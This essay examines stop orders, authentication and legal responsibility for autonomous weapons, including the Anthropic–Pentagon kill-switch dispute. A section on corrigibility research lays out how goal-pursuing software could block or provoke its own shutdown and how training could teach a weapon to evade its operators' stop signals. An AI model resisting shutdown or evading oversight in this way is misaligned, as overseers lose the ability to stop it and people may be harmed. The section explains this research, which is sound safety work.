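In the last case, jamming corrupts a message that seems to be a recall, so its authentication tag doesn't match. If the munition obeys every such message, an enemy without the key can stop it by sending damaged imitations, but if it ignores them all, it may miss a real recall.

Most of these messages could well be false. Suppose crews recall 1 mission in 100, and the enemy sends an imitation recall on 20 missions in 100. If jamming damages all of these messages, only about 1 in 21 is genuine. Ignoring a message makes sense if missing a real recall is less than 20 times as bad as a needless stop. Missing a real recall could easily be worse than that for a munition near a town, but may not be for one searching for warships in open sea.

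The difficulty is smaller if permission to attack expires. The munition can then attack only while it has a renewal it has verified, so it does not have to decide whether the recall is genuine. Until the renewal runs out, it could respond to a suspicious message by holding fire and moving to where reception is better. If it does this only once or twice per flight, an enemy sending fake messages can delay the attack only briefly.

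### What nuclear weapons can teach

Designers of nuclear weapons must ensure that a weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. They use some devices to guard against unauthorised people and others to guard against accidents.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock inside a weapon that prevents unauthorised people from arming it. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for US nuclear weapons based in Europe. On later versions, too many wrong codes disable the weapon, so a thief cannot try every combination.

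Strong and weak links are meant to prevent detonation in accidents such as a fire aboard a bomber. A strong link is a tough switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators and closes only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses that stray current is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in a fire. Designers choose the two so that the weak link fails before the heat can damage the strong link, so the weapon stops working before it loses its protection.

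Designers could make an autonomous munition fail in the same order. If the part that checks orders also supplies power to the firing circuit, an intruder who destroys the check also disables the warhead. But a weak link responds to heat, whose effects are fairly predictable, while an intruder in the software can look for a way to alter the check without destroying it.

The two demands on nuclear weapons also conflict. US ballistic-missile submarines went without PALs for decades, partly because a submarine cut off from its commanders could not have received the codes. Locks also depend on the people who use them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking codes set to eight zeros until the 1970s to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

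The comparison fails in a more basic way because a permissive action link (PAL) controls whether the attack starts. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. An autonomous munition may keep searching for half an hour after launch, and the hard problem is controlling it during that time. A nuclear weapon is also nearly always inactive and under guard, whereas an army may give thousands of cheap munitions to soldiers at the front, where the enemy can capture the weapons, control stations and codes together.

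Scharre argues that if armed forces cannot reliably keep track of nuclear weapons, they may do worse with weapons that seem less dangerous. He cites 13 nuclear near-misses between 1962 and 2002, and a 2007 flight in which a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear weapons across the United States without its crew knowing. Most of these incidents were failures of warning systems and handling rather than of locks, so they are better evidence about the people who operate weapons than about the devices inside the weapons.

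### The human as a fail-safe

Scharre's main argument for keeping people involved is that they can limit the damage after something goes wrong. As an example, he describes an American F-15E crew in the 1999 air war over Kosovo who were guiding a missile by its camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into a field. An enemy who had taken over the crew's link to the missile could have used it to steer the missile into the church.

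A person who fails to prevent a weapon's first mistake may still prevent later ones. Scharre compares two radar-homing weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator expects to find, while the Harpy munition can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy has far more opportunity to find one. A drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

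The number of wrong attacks depends on how often a faulty weapon attacks and how long someone takes to stop it. If it attacks every 10 seconds and its supervisor takes a minute to notice and stop it, it can make about six wrong attacks. If it has to wait for approval before each attack, the operator can stop it after the first. Scharre notes that even a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft could do so hundreds of times in a large war with millions of encounters.

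Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, both times with people in the loop. Scharre blames unwarranted trust in the automation, but argues that the operators were able to halt the system before it killed more people. Scharre is comparing the real Patriot with an imagined one that nobody could stop, so the comparison cannot show how many deaths the operators prevented. The day after the loss of the British Tornado, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, which suggests that the operators had not fixed the problem.

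Speed strictly limits what people can do. Scharre writes that a driver who isn't paying attention to a self-driving car on a crowded motorway has "merely the illusion of control", even with hands near the wheel. More than 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without approval, because a large missile attack would overwhelm an operator.

People also need to understand what is going wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators facing about 2,000 alarms took 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, and some of their actions made matters worse. A crew whose munition behaves oddly may have less than a minute to work out why, and an intruder could have altered their video feed. This is a reason to give the crew an order such as "hold fire" that helps whatever the cause, instead of expecting them to diagnose the problem correctly.

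### The F-35 and the alleged kill switch

A commander may not be the only person who can stop a weapon. Its manufacturer writes the updates, holds the keys that sign them and supplies the spare parts. A foreign buyer therefore has to consider that the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's government, could shut the weapon down.

In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The F-35 has a pilot, but autonomous weapons raise the same question of who controls the software. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the statement came after two allies said they were reconsidering their future fighters. *There Is No Kill Switch*, on the website of the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

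The denial came from parties that want to sell the aircraft, but the chief of defence of Belgium, a customer, also said he had "no indication" that remote disabling was possible. None of these accounts presents evidence of a switch. However, a buyer who cannot inspect all the software cannot rule one out.

Critics' claim that exported F-35s depend on foreign support is better supported than the claim that they have a kill switch. According to TWZ's *You Don't Need a Kill Switch to Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025), the Belgian general said the jets depend on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating between the countries that fly them. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* argues that the jet's need for American software amounts to a kill switch.

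That goes a little too far, because the speed of a shutdown matters. A kill switch could ground a fleet mid-battle, but a fleet without parts or updates would lose its usefulness over weeks or months, which leaves time to negotiate or finish the fighting. For an air force planning to use its jets for 30 years, though, dependence on parts and updates may be the more important risk.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

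In 2026 the Pentagon raised the same worry about one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. In March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of defence systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

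The US government said in a court filing that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if the company felt that someone was crossing its red lines, according to an AFP report in Dawn. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April filing in which the company denied this, saying that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic has no view into it, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch.

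Anthropic's account looks stronger on whether a supplier can change a model during operations. A model is a large file of numbers, and if the customer runs it on a closed network, the supplier cannot reach it. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that Anthropic's lawyer told a California court that the company could not alter Claude or cut off access once it was on government systems, and that the government's lawyer did not dispute this. The claim would not hold for a model running on the supplier's own servers.

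The government's fear that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, which its lawyer raised, is more plausible. Any software supplier could do that, but having the opportunity doesn't show that Anthropic intended to. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing should reveal an open refusal to do certain tasks, but it may miss a change that stays dormant until something triggers it.

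Nobody disputes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that this counted as manipulating the product under one supply-chain law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the ruling depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A month earlier, the California court had ruled for Anthropic under a different law, which requires an "adversary" to be behind the sabotage. The two courts applied different definitions, and the appeals court's reasoning did not depend on a kill switch.

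An army can reduce a supplier's power by requiring both of them to sign every software update, so that neither can change the weapon alone. But the supplier could still refuse to sign, and a weapon that never receives updates keeps every flaw that an enemy has found. So the army also needs the right and the knowledge to repair the software without the supplier.

### Software that learns to avoid interruption

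The threats to a stop order discussed so far come from people. AI safety researchers have also asked whether software that pursues a goal could have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Their work is theoretical, and they did not study a weapon in any of the papers discussed here.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyse software that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing a mission and 2 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance of a stop order. Leaving the stop button alone gives an expected score of 6 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2). If the software can block the button for a 1-point penalty, it scores 9, so it blocks the button. Raising the score for shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone now gives 15, but provoking someone into pressing it gives 20, so the software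 might do something alarming to get a stop order.

Soares and colleagues wanted software that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only subsystems that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. One proposal, utility indifference, adds a bonus to the score for shutting down so that it equals the score the software expects from continuing. If continuing scores 10 and shutting down scores 2, the bonus is 8, and the software gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If blocking the button takes away 1 point, the software gets only 9 by blocking it, so it has no reason to do so.

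This approach provably removes the software's incentive to spend resources on blocking the shutdown button, but the software will not accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown mechanism working. If a lead drone wrote instructions for other drones, it would have no reason to spend effort on making them obey a stop order.

The bonus can also reward software for pressing its own shutdown button. Suppose the software scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, it continues only on heads, when it scores 10. The bonus is based on the score it gets when it continues, so it now gets 10 on tails too, and its expected score rises to 10. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions.

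*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach, in which a robot is uncertain whether its planned action would help the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad and blocks it only when it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average, so the robot waits and does not disable its off switch.

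*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains if it is unsure whether its action is good or bad. The result weakens when people make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not have an off switch within the child's reach. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to allow shutdown if it is too certain of the goal and knows that the person is irrational. Too much uncertainty makes the robot inefficient, because it keeps asking the person what to do.

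The game has no enemy in it, but adding one is straightforward. An enemy at the switch would block good actions and allow bad ones, which makes waiting worth −4 (0.4 × −10). If the chance that the enemy is at the switch is *e*, waiting is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

This falls below the 2 points for acting at once when *e* is above 40%. A weapon built on this principle would then have a reason to disable its off switch, even while trying to serve its owner. Good authentication lowers *e* because few false orders pass the check. Here better security makes the weapon easier to control, which contradicts the conclusion that improving one must weaken the other.

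*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds another reason an AI might resist shutdown. In the original game, the person sees everything relevant. If the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have a reason to disable the switch even when both want the same result. A munition often has a better view of its target than a crew with a poor video link, so its software might calculate that the crew was stopping a good attack because they couldn't see the target well. But the crew may know about a ceasefire that the munition has no data on.

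### Training a weapon to survive interference

Armies have good reasons to train software to resist jamming and false orders. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions in simulation, and a training program reinforces the actions that raise a score. Suppose the score depends on completed attacks, and each simulated mission includes an enemy who tries to interrupt it. The software may learn to fly the aircraft behind hills, where the jammer's signal is weak. The crew's stop signal is also weak there, so the training has rewarded a habit that makes the software harder for its operators to stop, although nobody told it to avoid them.

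The software is more likely to learn to evade genuine stops if its training contains many hostile interruptions and few genuine stops, because it never loses points for evading a genuine one. Designers can include genuine stops and make sure that obeying them loses the software no points, though Soares and colleagues' results show how easily such scoring goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong that some learning methods still learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interrupted them, provided there are limits on how often people do so.

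It would be a mistake to attribute much intention to present weapons. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make simple software stop at the press of a button, and that the problem begins when software can consider options such as disabling the button or manipulating people. Classifiers and autopilots do not make such plans. But the tendency to fly behind hills requires no such planning, so it could appear in much simpler software.

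A firing circuit that the learned software cannot access would still stop the weapon from firing if the software had learned unsafe behavior, but only if the stop order arrived. If permission to attack expires unless the crew renews it, the software has an incentive to stay in contact, because avoiding contact would leave it unable to attack. Testers would still need to check for hasty attacks, which the software may learn to make if it is rewarded only for attacks before its permission expires.

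## What law and military policy require

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons or mentions hacking them. The general law of war binds states but does not mention software. National policy can be much more detailed, but a government can change it on its own. Texts from the UN talks address autonomous weapons directly but so far are not legally binding.

### The US directive in 2012 and 2023

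The most detailed policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The security clauses changed:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threat that designers must consider | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Protection they must build in | Safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance | System safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity |
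| Limits within which the weapon must finish an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |

The 2012 phrase describes someone else taking control of the weapon. It does not cover a munition that falls into a field after an enemy jams it, because nobody has taken control from the owner. "Interfering" covers that case as well as false navigation signals. It also fits the public record better, since enemies have disabled and misled many drones but are not known to have commanded an autonomous one. The practical difference between the two versions is smaller than the wording suggests, because under the 2012 version designers also had to guard against unintended engagements, which include a misled weapon hitting the wrong target.

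If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended limits, both versions require it to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. This works like an expiring permission, except that the commander sets the limit before launch and could make it as long as the flight.

Both versions also require clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. Neither requires deactivation to be possible after launch, so a munition without a radio could arguably comply if its crew could switch it off on the ground.

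Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned vehicle could skip the most senior review only if losing communications would not make it start choosing its own targets. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version doesn't mention communications. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that are not meant to work autonomously in any mode, so a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed should not qualify for the exemption.

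In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense added duties that continue after a weapon enters service. Officials must monitor whether changes in the design or the battlefield require new tests of the weapon's ability to resist interference. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original approval. A new enemy technique does not by itself trigger this review for an unmodified weapon. AI in a weapon must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

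The directive sets no minimum level of security. It requires protection "appropriate" to the possible consequences, and no clause requires authenticated orders or a separate firing circuit. This lets the directive cover very different weapons, but it also lets an official decide that signing messages is too much trouble for a cheap drone.

Testing should give "appropriate" a more specific meaning. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the directive itself, the adaptive adversaries in such tests should take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial in which nobody tries to jam or deceive the weapon would not meet that standard. Programme officials could still dispute whether a test is "realistic", as they did when they dismissed some of the test results that the Government Accountability Office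 reviewed in 2018.

Policy is also easy to waive or replace. The 2012 version let officials request a waiver of most of the senior review's requirements in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review could never be waived. The update the president ordered in June 2026 did not require any other country's agreement.

### Promises to be able to switch off

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive applies to weapons. The "Governable" principle requires engineers to give AI systems the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to give people the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains another. The United States launched the declaration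 in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. NATO's principle and the declaration are political commitments and create no legal duty. The declaration is also looser than the Pentagon's principle, since it gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard that states should have.

All three texts tie deactivation to unintended behaviour, which is too narrow. A munition that continues its search after a ceasefire begins is behaving as intended, but its owner still needs to stop it. A hijacked munition may also behave normally until its last turn.

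The principles do not cover unauthorized use of the switch. The patrol robot with the unprotected app satisfied the principle on a literal reading because it had an emergency stop, even though an attacker on its network could trigger it. The ability to deactivate a weapon needs to come with a duty to keep the enemy from doing so. The US directive imposes such a duty, but NATO's principles and the declaration do not link that duty to the ability to deactivate.

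### From hacking to deactivation in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the mines protocol. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), anyone developing or acquiring such a weapon should consider physical security and "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", along with the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring it. States thereby acknowledged the problem, but the commitment was weak because a state can "consider" a risk and then do nothing about it.

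The draft that the GGE on LAWS produced in December 2025 is longer and more precise but contains no cybersecurity measure, though some of its clauses come close. One would prohibit using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. One could argue that nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon an enemy can easily redirect, but anyone making that argument would need to show that redirection was likely, not merely possible.

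Another clause says that the weapon itself should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly "without human intervention". It was written with machine learning in mind. But an intruder who redraws the search area is also a human intervening, so the clause as worded doesn't cover the most dangerous change. The draft also calls for tests that include realistic simulations, but it doesn't mention simulating an enemy.

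### What "and/or" permits

On shutdown, the GGE on LAWS draft says that states should ensure that someone can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. With "and/or", either half is enough:

| Weapon | Does it satisfy the clause? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has a radio for stop orders but no automatic mechanism | Yes | A jammer blocks the order and the attack goes ahead |
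| Has a self-destruct timer but no radio | Yes | Nobody can call it off before the timer runs out |
| Has both | Yes | An enemy may forge the order or tamper with the timer |
| Has neither | No | Nothing stops it until it runs out of fuel |

If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive an operator's orders. Adding a timer would make the drone satisfy the clause, but it might not have saved the three people who died.

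The wording has a fair justification. Requiring both halves would outlaw every weapon without a radio, and armies build such weapons because enemies jam radio links. Requiring only a self-destruct mechanism would make little sense for a ship's gun whose crew sits beside it. A stricter clause could accommodate both cases by requiring every weapon to lose its ability to attack after a set time, and every weapon with a receiver to obey authenticated stop orders.

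The clause also does not define "timely", which could mean two seconds or ten minutes. Unlike the mines protocol, it sets no failure rates. Because it uses "should", even a weapon with neither safeguard would breach only a recommendation.

### How the text shrank in 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists a revised text dated 5 June 2026, draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. Supporters of a treaty liked the July draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called that draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and urged states to keep its requirements on human control, realistic testing, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

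Traceability and explainability matter most for a compromised weapon, because investigators need them to work out whether an enemy or a bug caused a strike. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session early in the final week, records a dispute over the four concepts, in which Pakistan's delegate argued that each serves a separate purpose. A commander can judge a weapon's likely effects only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and nobody can investigate a strike unless someone built in traceability and explainability beforehand.

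Russia answered that the terms were unclear and that it could not see how states would apply them, and it offered to help define them. Its objection to the drafting was reasonable, since "explainable" can mean anything from a readable log to a full account of why a classifier chose one label. But Russia also wanted to delete the paragraph on internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, which it saw as interference in domestic affairs. The United States said that several other paragraphs misstated the law of war or went beyond the group's mandate. For example, it objected to a separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that existing rules already cover them.

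On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but agreed to proceed.

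Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final report lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to all four of the concepts that Pakistan had defended. The final report also refers only to the law of war, where the earlier text had referred to international law in general. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states responsible. Austria corroborated the account of late cuts when it told a later meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

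For security, the most serious cut may be "design and development". Engineers have to build in most of the protections against an intruder, such as secure boot or a separate firing circuit, while they are designing the weapon, because a commander cannot add them when it is about to be used.

Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the deletions. This is only weak evidence that the clause survived in some form, because drafters could have changed or dropped it in an earlier revision.

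Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main intended purpose. A drone that a pilot normally flies, but that can choose its own targets once someone jams it, would therefore count as autonomous. According to the same United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control.

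### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's parties in August as ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Human Rights Watch reports that by September the coalition counted 70 parties, along with six states outside the convention. The chair put the number of parties at 128, so about 55% were in support. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a mandate.

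States disagreed sharply in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records Austria saying that another mandate merely to discuss the issue would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The United States had pressed its legal objections in the expert group but also said it could work with the ideas of limiting and anticipating a weapon's effects.

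The conference agreed on a compromise. Anews reports that an expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one there instead. Russia has said that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers would also not bind the armies most likely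 to use these weapons.

The new mandate goes further than earlier ones, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument, but the result may still not mention security. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants much stricter rules, asked in August for only two additional paragraphs. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to targets that the ICRC classes as military by nature, such as tanks and radars. If false signals sent a weapon to the wrong place, the second rule would limit the harm as long as the weapon's classifier still worked, but it would do little against an intruder who could change the target list.

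India and Armenia came closer to the subject by asking for the text to address diversion, in which weapons end up with people who were never meant to have them. India was still asking for this on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript. States usually think of diversion as theft or illegal resale, but taking over a munition by radio has the same result, so negotiators who want a cybersecurity clause could reasonably start with diversion.

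### Must a state secure its weapons?

Until such a clause exists, any legal duty has to come from general rules, mainly those in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extends the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined the protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not, but some of its rules bind them as customary law.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The argument for including cybersecurity is that a review must consider how the weapon will behave in war, when the enemy will try to interfere with it. However, lawyers have traditionally read the article as covering a weapon's normal, expected use. Almost any weapon can be used unlawfully, so a review that had to rule out every possible misuse would reject even ordinary weapons such as rifles.

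Both sides have a point, and whether the review should cover interference probably depends on the kind of interference. Jamming is so common that a munition's behaviour when jammed is part of its normal use. If a jammed munition attacks whatever is nearest, reviewers should identify that. An enemy who steals a well-guarded key is more like a thief who steals a rifle. Article 36 also requires a state only to reach a decision about the weapon, and does not require the state to repair it. A poorly secured weapon would fail the review only if its users could not direct it at a military target or limit its effects.

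Article 57 requires anyone who plans or carries out an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, with a view to avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Switching on message signing takes almost no effort, so an army could hardly call it infeasible. Rewriting a cheap drone's software so that engineers can prove it correct may well be infeasible in the middle of a war. A commander who plans to use a drone near a town has a legal reason to choose one with message signing over one without it, if both are available.

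Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their military operations. This duty is wide enough to include how they look after a weapon in flight. It therefore applies despite the objection that the article concerns the attacker's own attack, and that if an enemy takes over a munition and sends it elsewhere, the resulting attack is the enemy's.

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They cannot do this once they have launched a munition that has no receiver. This does not make such munitions unlawful, since an artillery shell cannot be recalled either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a munition may search for half an hour as buses and ambulances move about below it. Its owner therefore has to set the area, duration and permitted targets more carefully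 before launch when less can be corrected afterwards.

Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control against the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. A government therefore has a duty to secure a sentry gun or missile battery in one of its own cities, where a hijacked weapon would endanger its people. The article does not protect civilians on the enemy's side of the front or in a third country.

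Together, these articles support a duty to take feasible precautions against foreseeable interference, but not a duty to prevent every intrusion. A state that protected its weapons competently would have met the duty even if it lost one to a highly skilled attacker. The argument's weak point is that no article mentions cybersecurity, so a government can deny that the duty exists, and no international court has ruled on it.

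### An enemy redirects a weapon and civilians die

Suppose state A launches a munition to search for tanks. Soldiers of state B have obtained the key that authenticates the munition's orders, and they use it to send the munition to a market, where it kills 12 people.

State B is responsible for the attack because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The soldiers who chose the market as the target committed a war crime. It makes no difference that the munition belonged to A, just as it would make no difference if they had shelled the market with a gun captured from A.

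The GGE on LAWS draft says that states remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons. State A decided to attack tanks, so the attack on the market was not A's. If A is responsible for anything, it is for failing to protect the weapon.

The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court awarded Britain the full amount claimed. A state can therefore owe compensation for all of the damage even if someone else directly caused it.

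The precedent helps the victims only if A knew of the danger, or must have known. How the enemy got in therefore matters a great deal:

| How state B did it | Responsibility of state B | Responsibility of state A |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a well-protected key | Full responsibility for the attack | Probably none |
| Used a publicly known flaw that A had left open | Full responsibility for the attack | Possibly, for failing to take feasible precautions |
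| Bribed a technician in A's army | Full responsibility for the attack | Possibly, for the technician's act as well |
| Pushed the munition off course without choosing where it would land | Depends on the care it took | Depends on what it should have expected when it launched |

Public records of flaws make it harder to claim ignorance. Official databases have listed the danger of operating MAVLink drones without message signing since March 2026, so anyone who has armed such a drone since then had public warning.

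The bribed technician poses a problem for A because Additional Protocol I makes each side responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts against orders. A could argue that the technician was working for B. Whether A is responsible might depend on whether he used his official access to load the altered software.

The last row is the most common in practice, since Ukraine's defenders regularly push drones off course without controlling where they fall. A defender who does this over a city is trying to protect people, and the drone would have exploded somewhere anyway. The attacker knew that false signals were likely, so if the drone cannot stay near its target under those conditions, the launch itself is legally problematic. A defender who deliberately steered drones towards a neighbouring country could not justify it in the same way.

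Any of this would be hard to prove. If A's munition hits a market, A has reason to blame hackers for its own mistake, and B has reason to pass off a hijacking as a malfunction. A also holds most of the evidence, including the order logs and the approved software. In the Corfu Channel case, the court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the proof lay. A court could treat A's logs the same way and draw its own conclusions if A refused to release them. The logs are useful as evidence only if an intruder could not have rewritten them, which is one practical reason for the traceability requirement that the UN talks dropped.

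Poor security is much less likely to lead to criminal liability than to compensation. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes, but the enemy's hackers are not their subordinates. The war crime of attacking civilians also requires intent. A commander who kept launching munitions after learning that the enemy had the key to them would have ignored the duty to take precautions, and might face a court martial at home. But a prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander meant to kill civilians.

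The manufacturer may also escape liability. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) generally protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government of the dangers it knew about. That rule gives a manufacturer a reason to report flaws to the army, which can then no longer say that it did not know about them.
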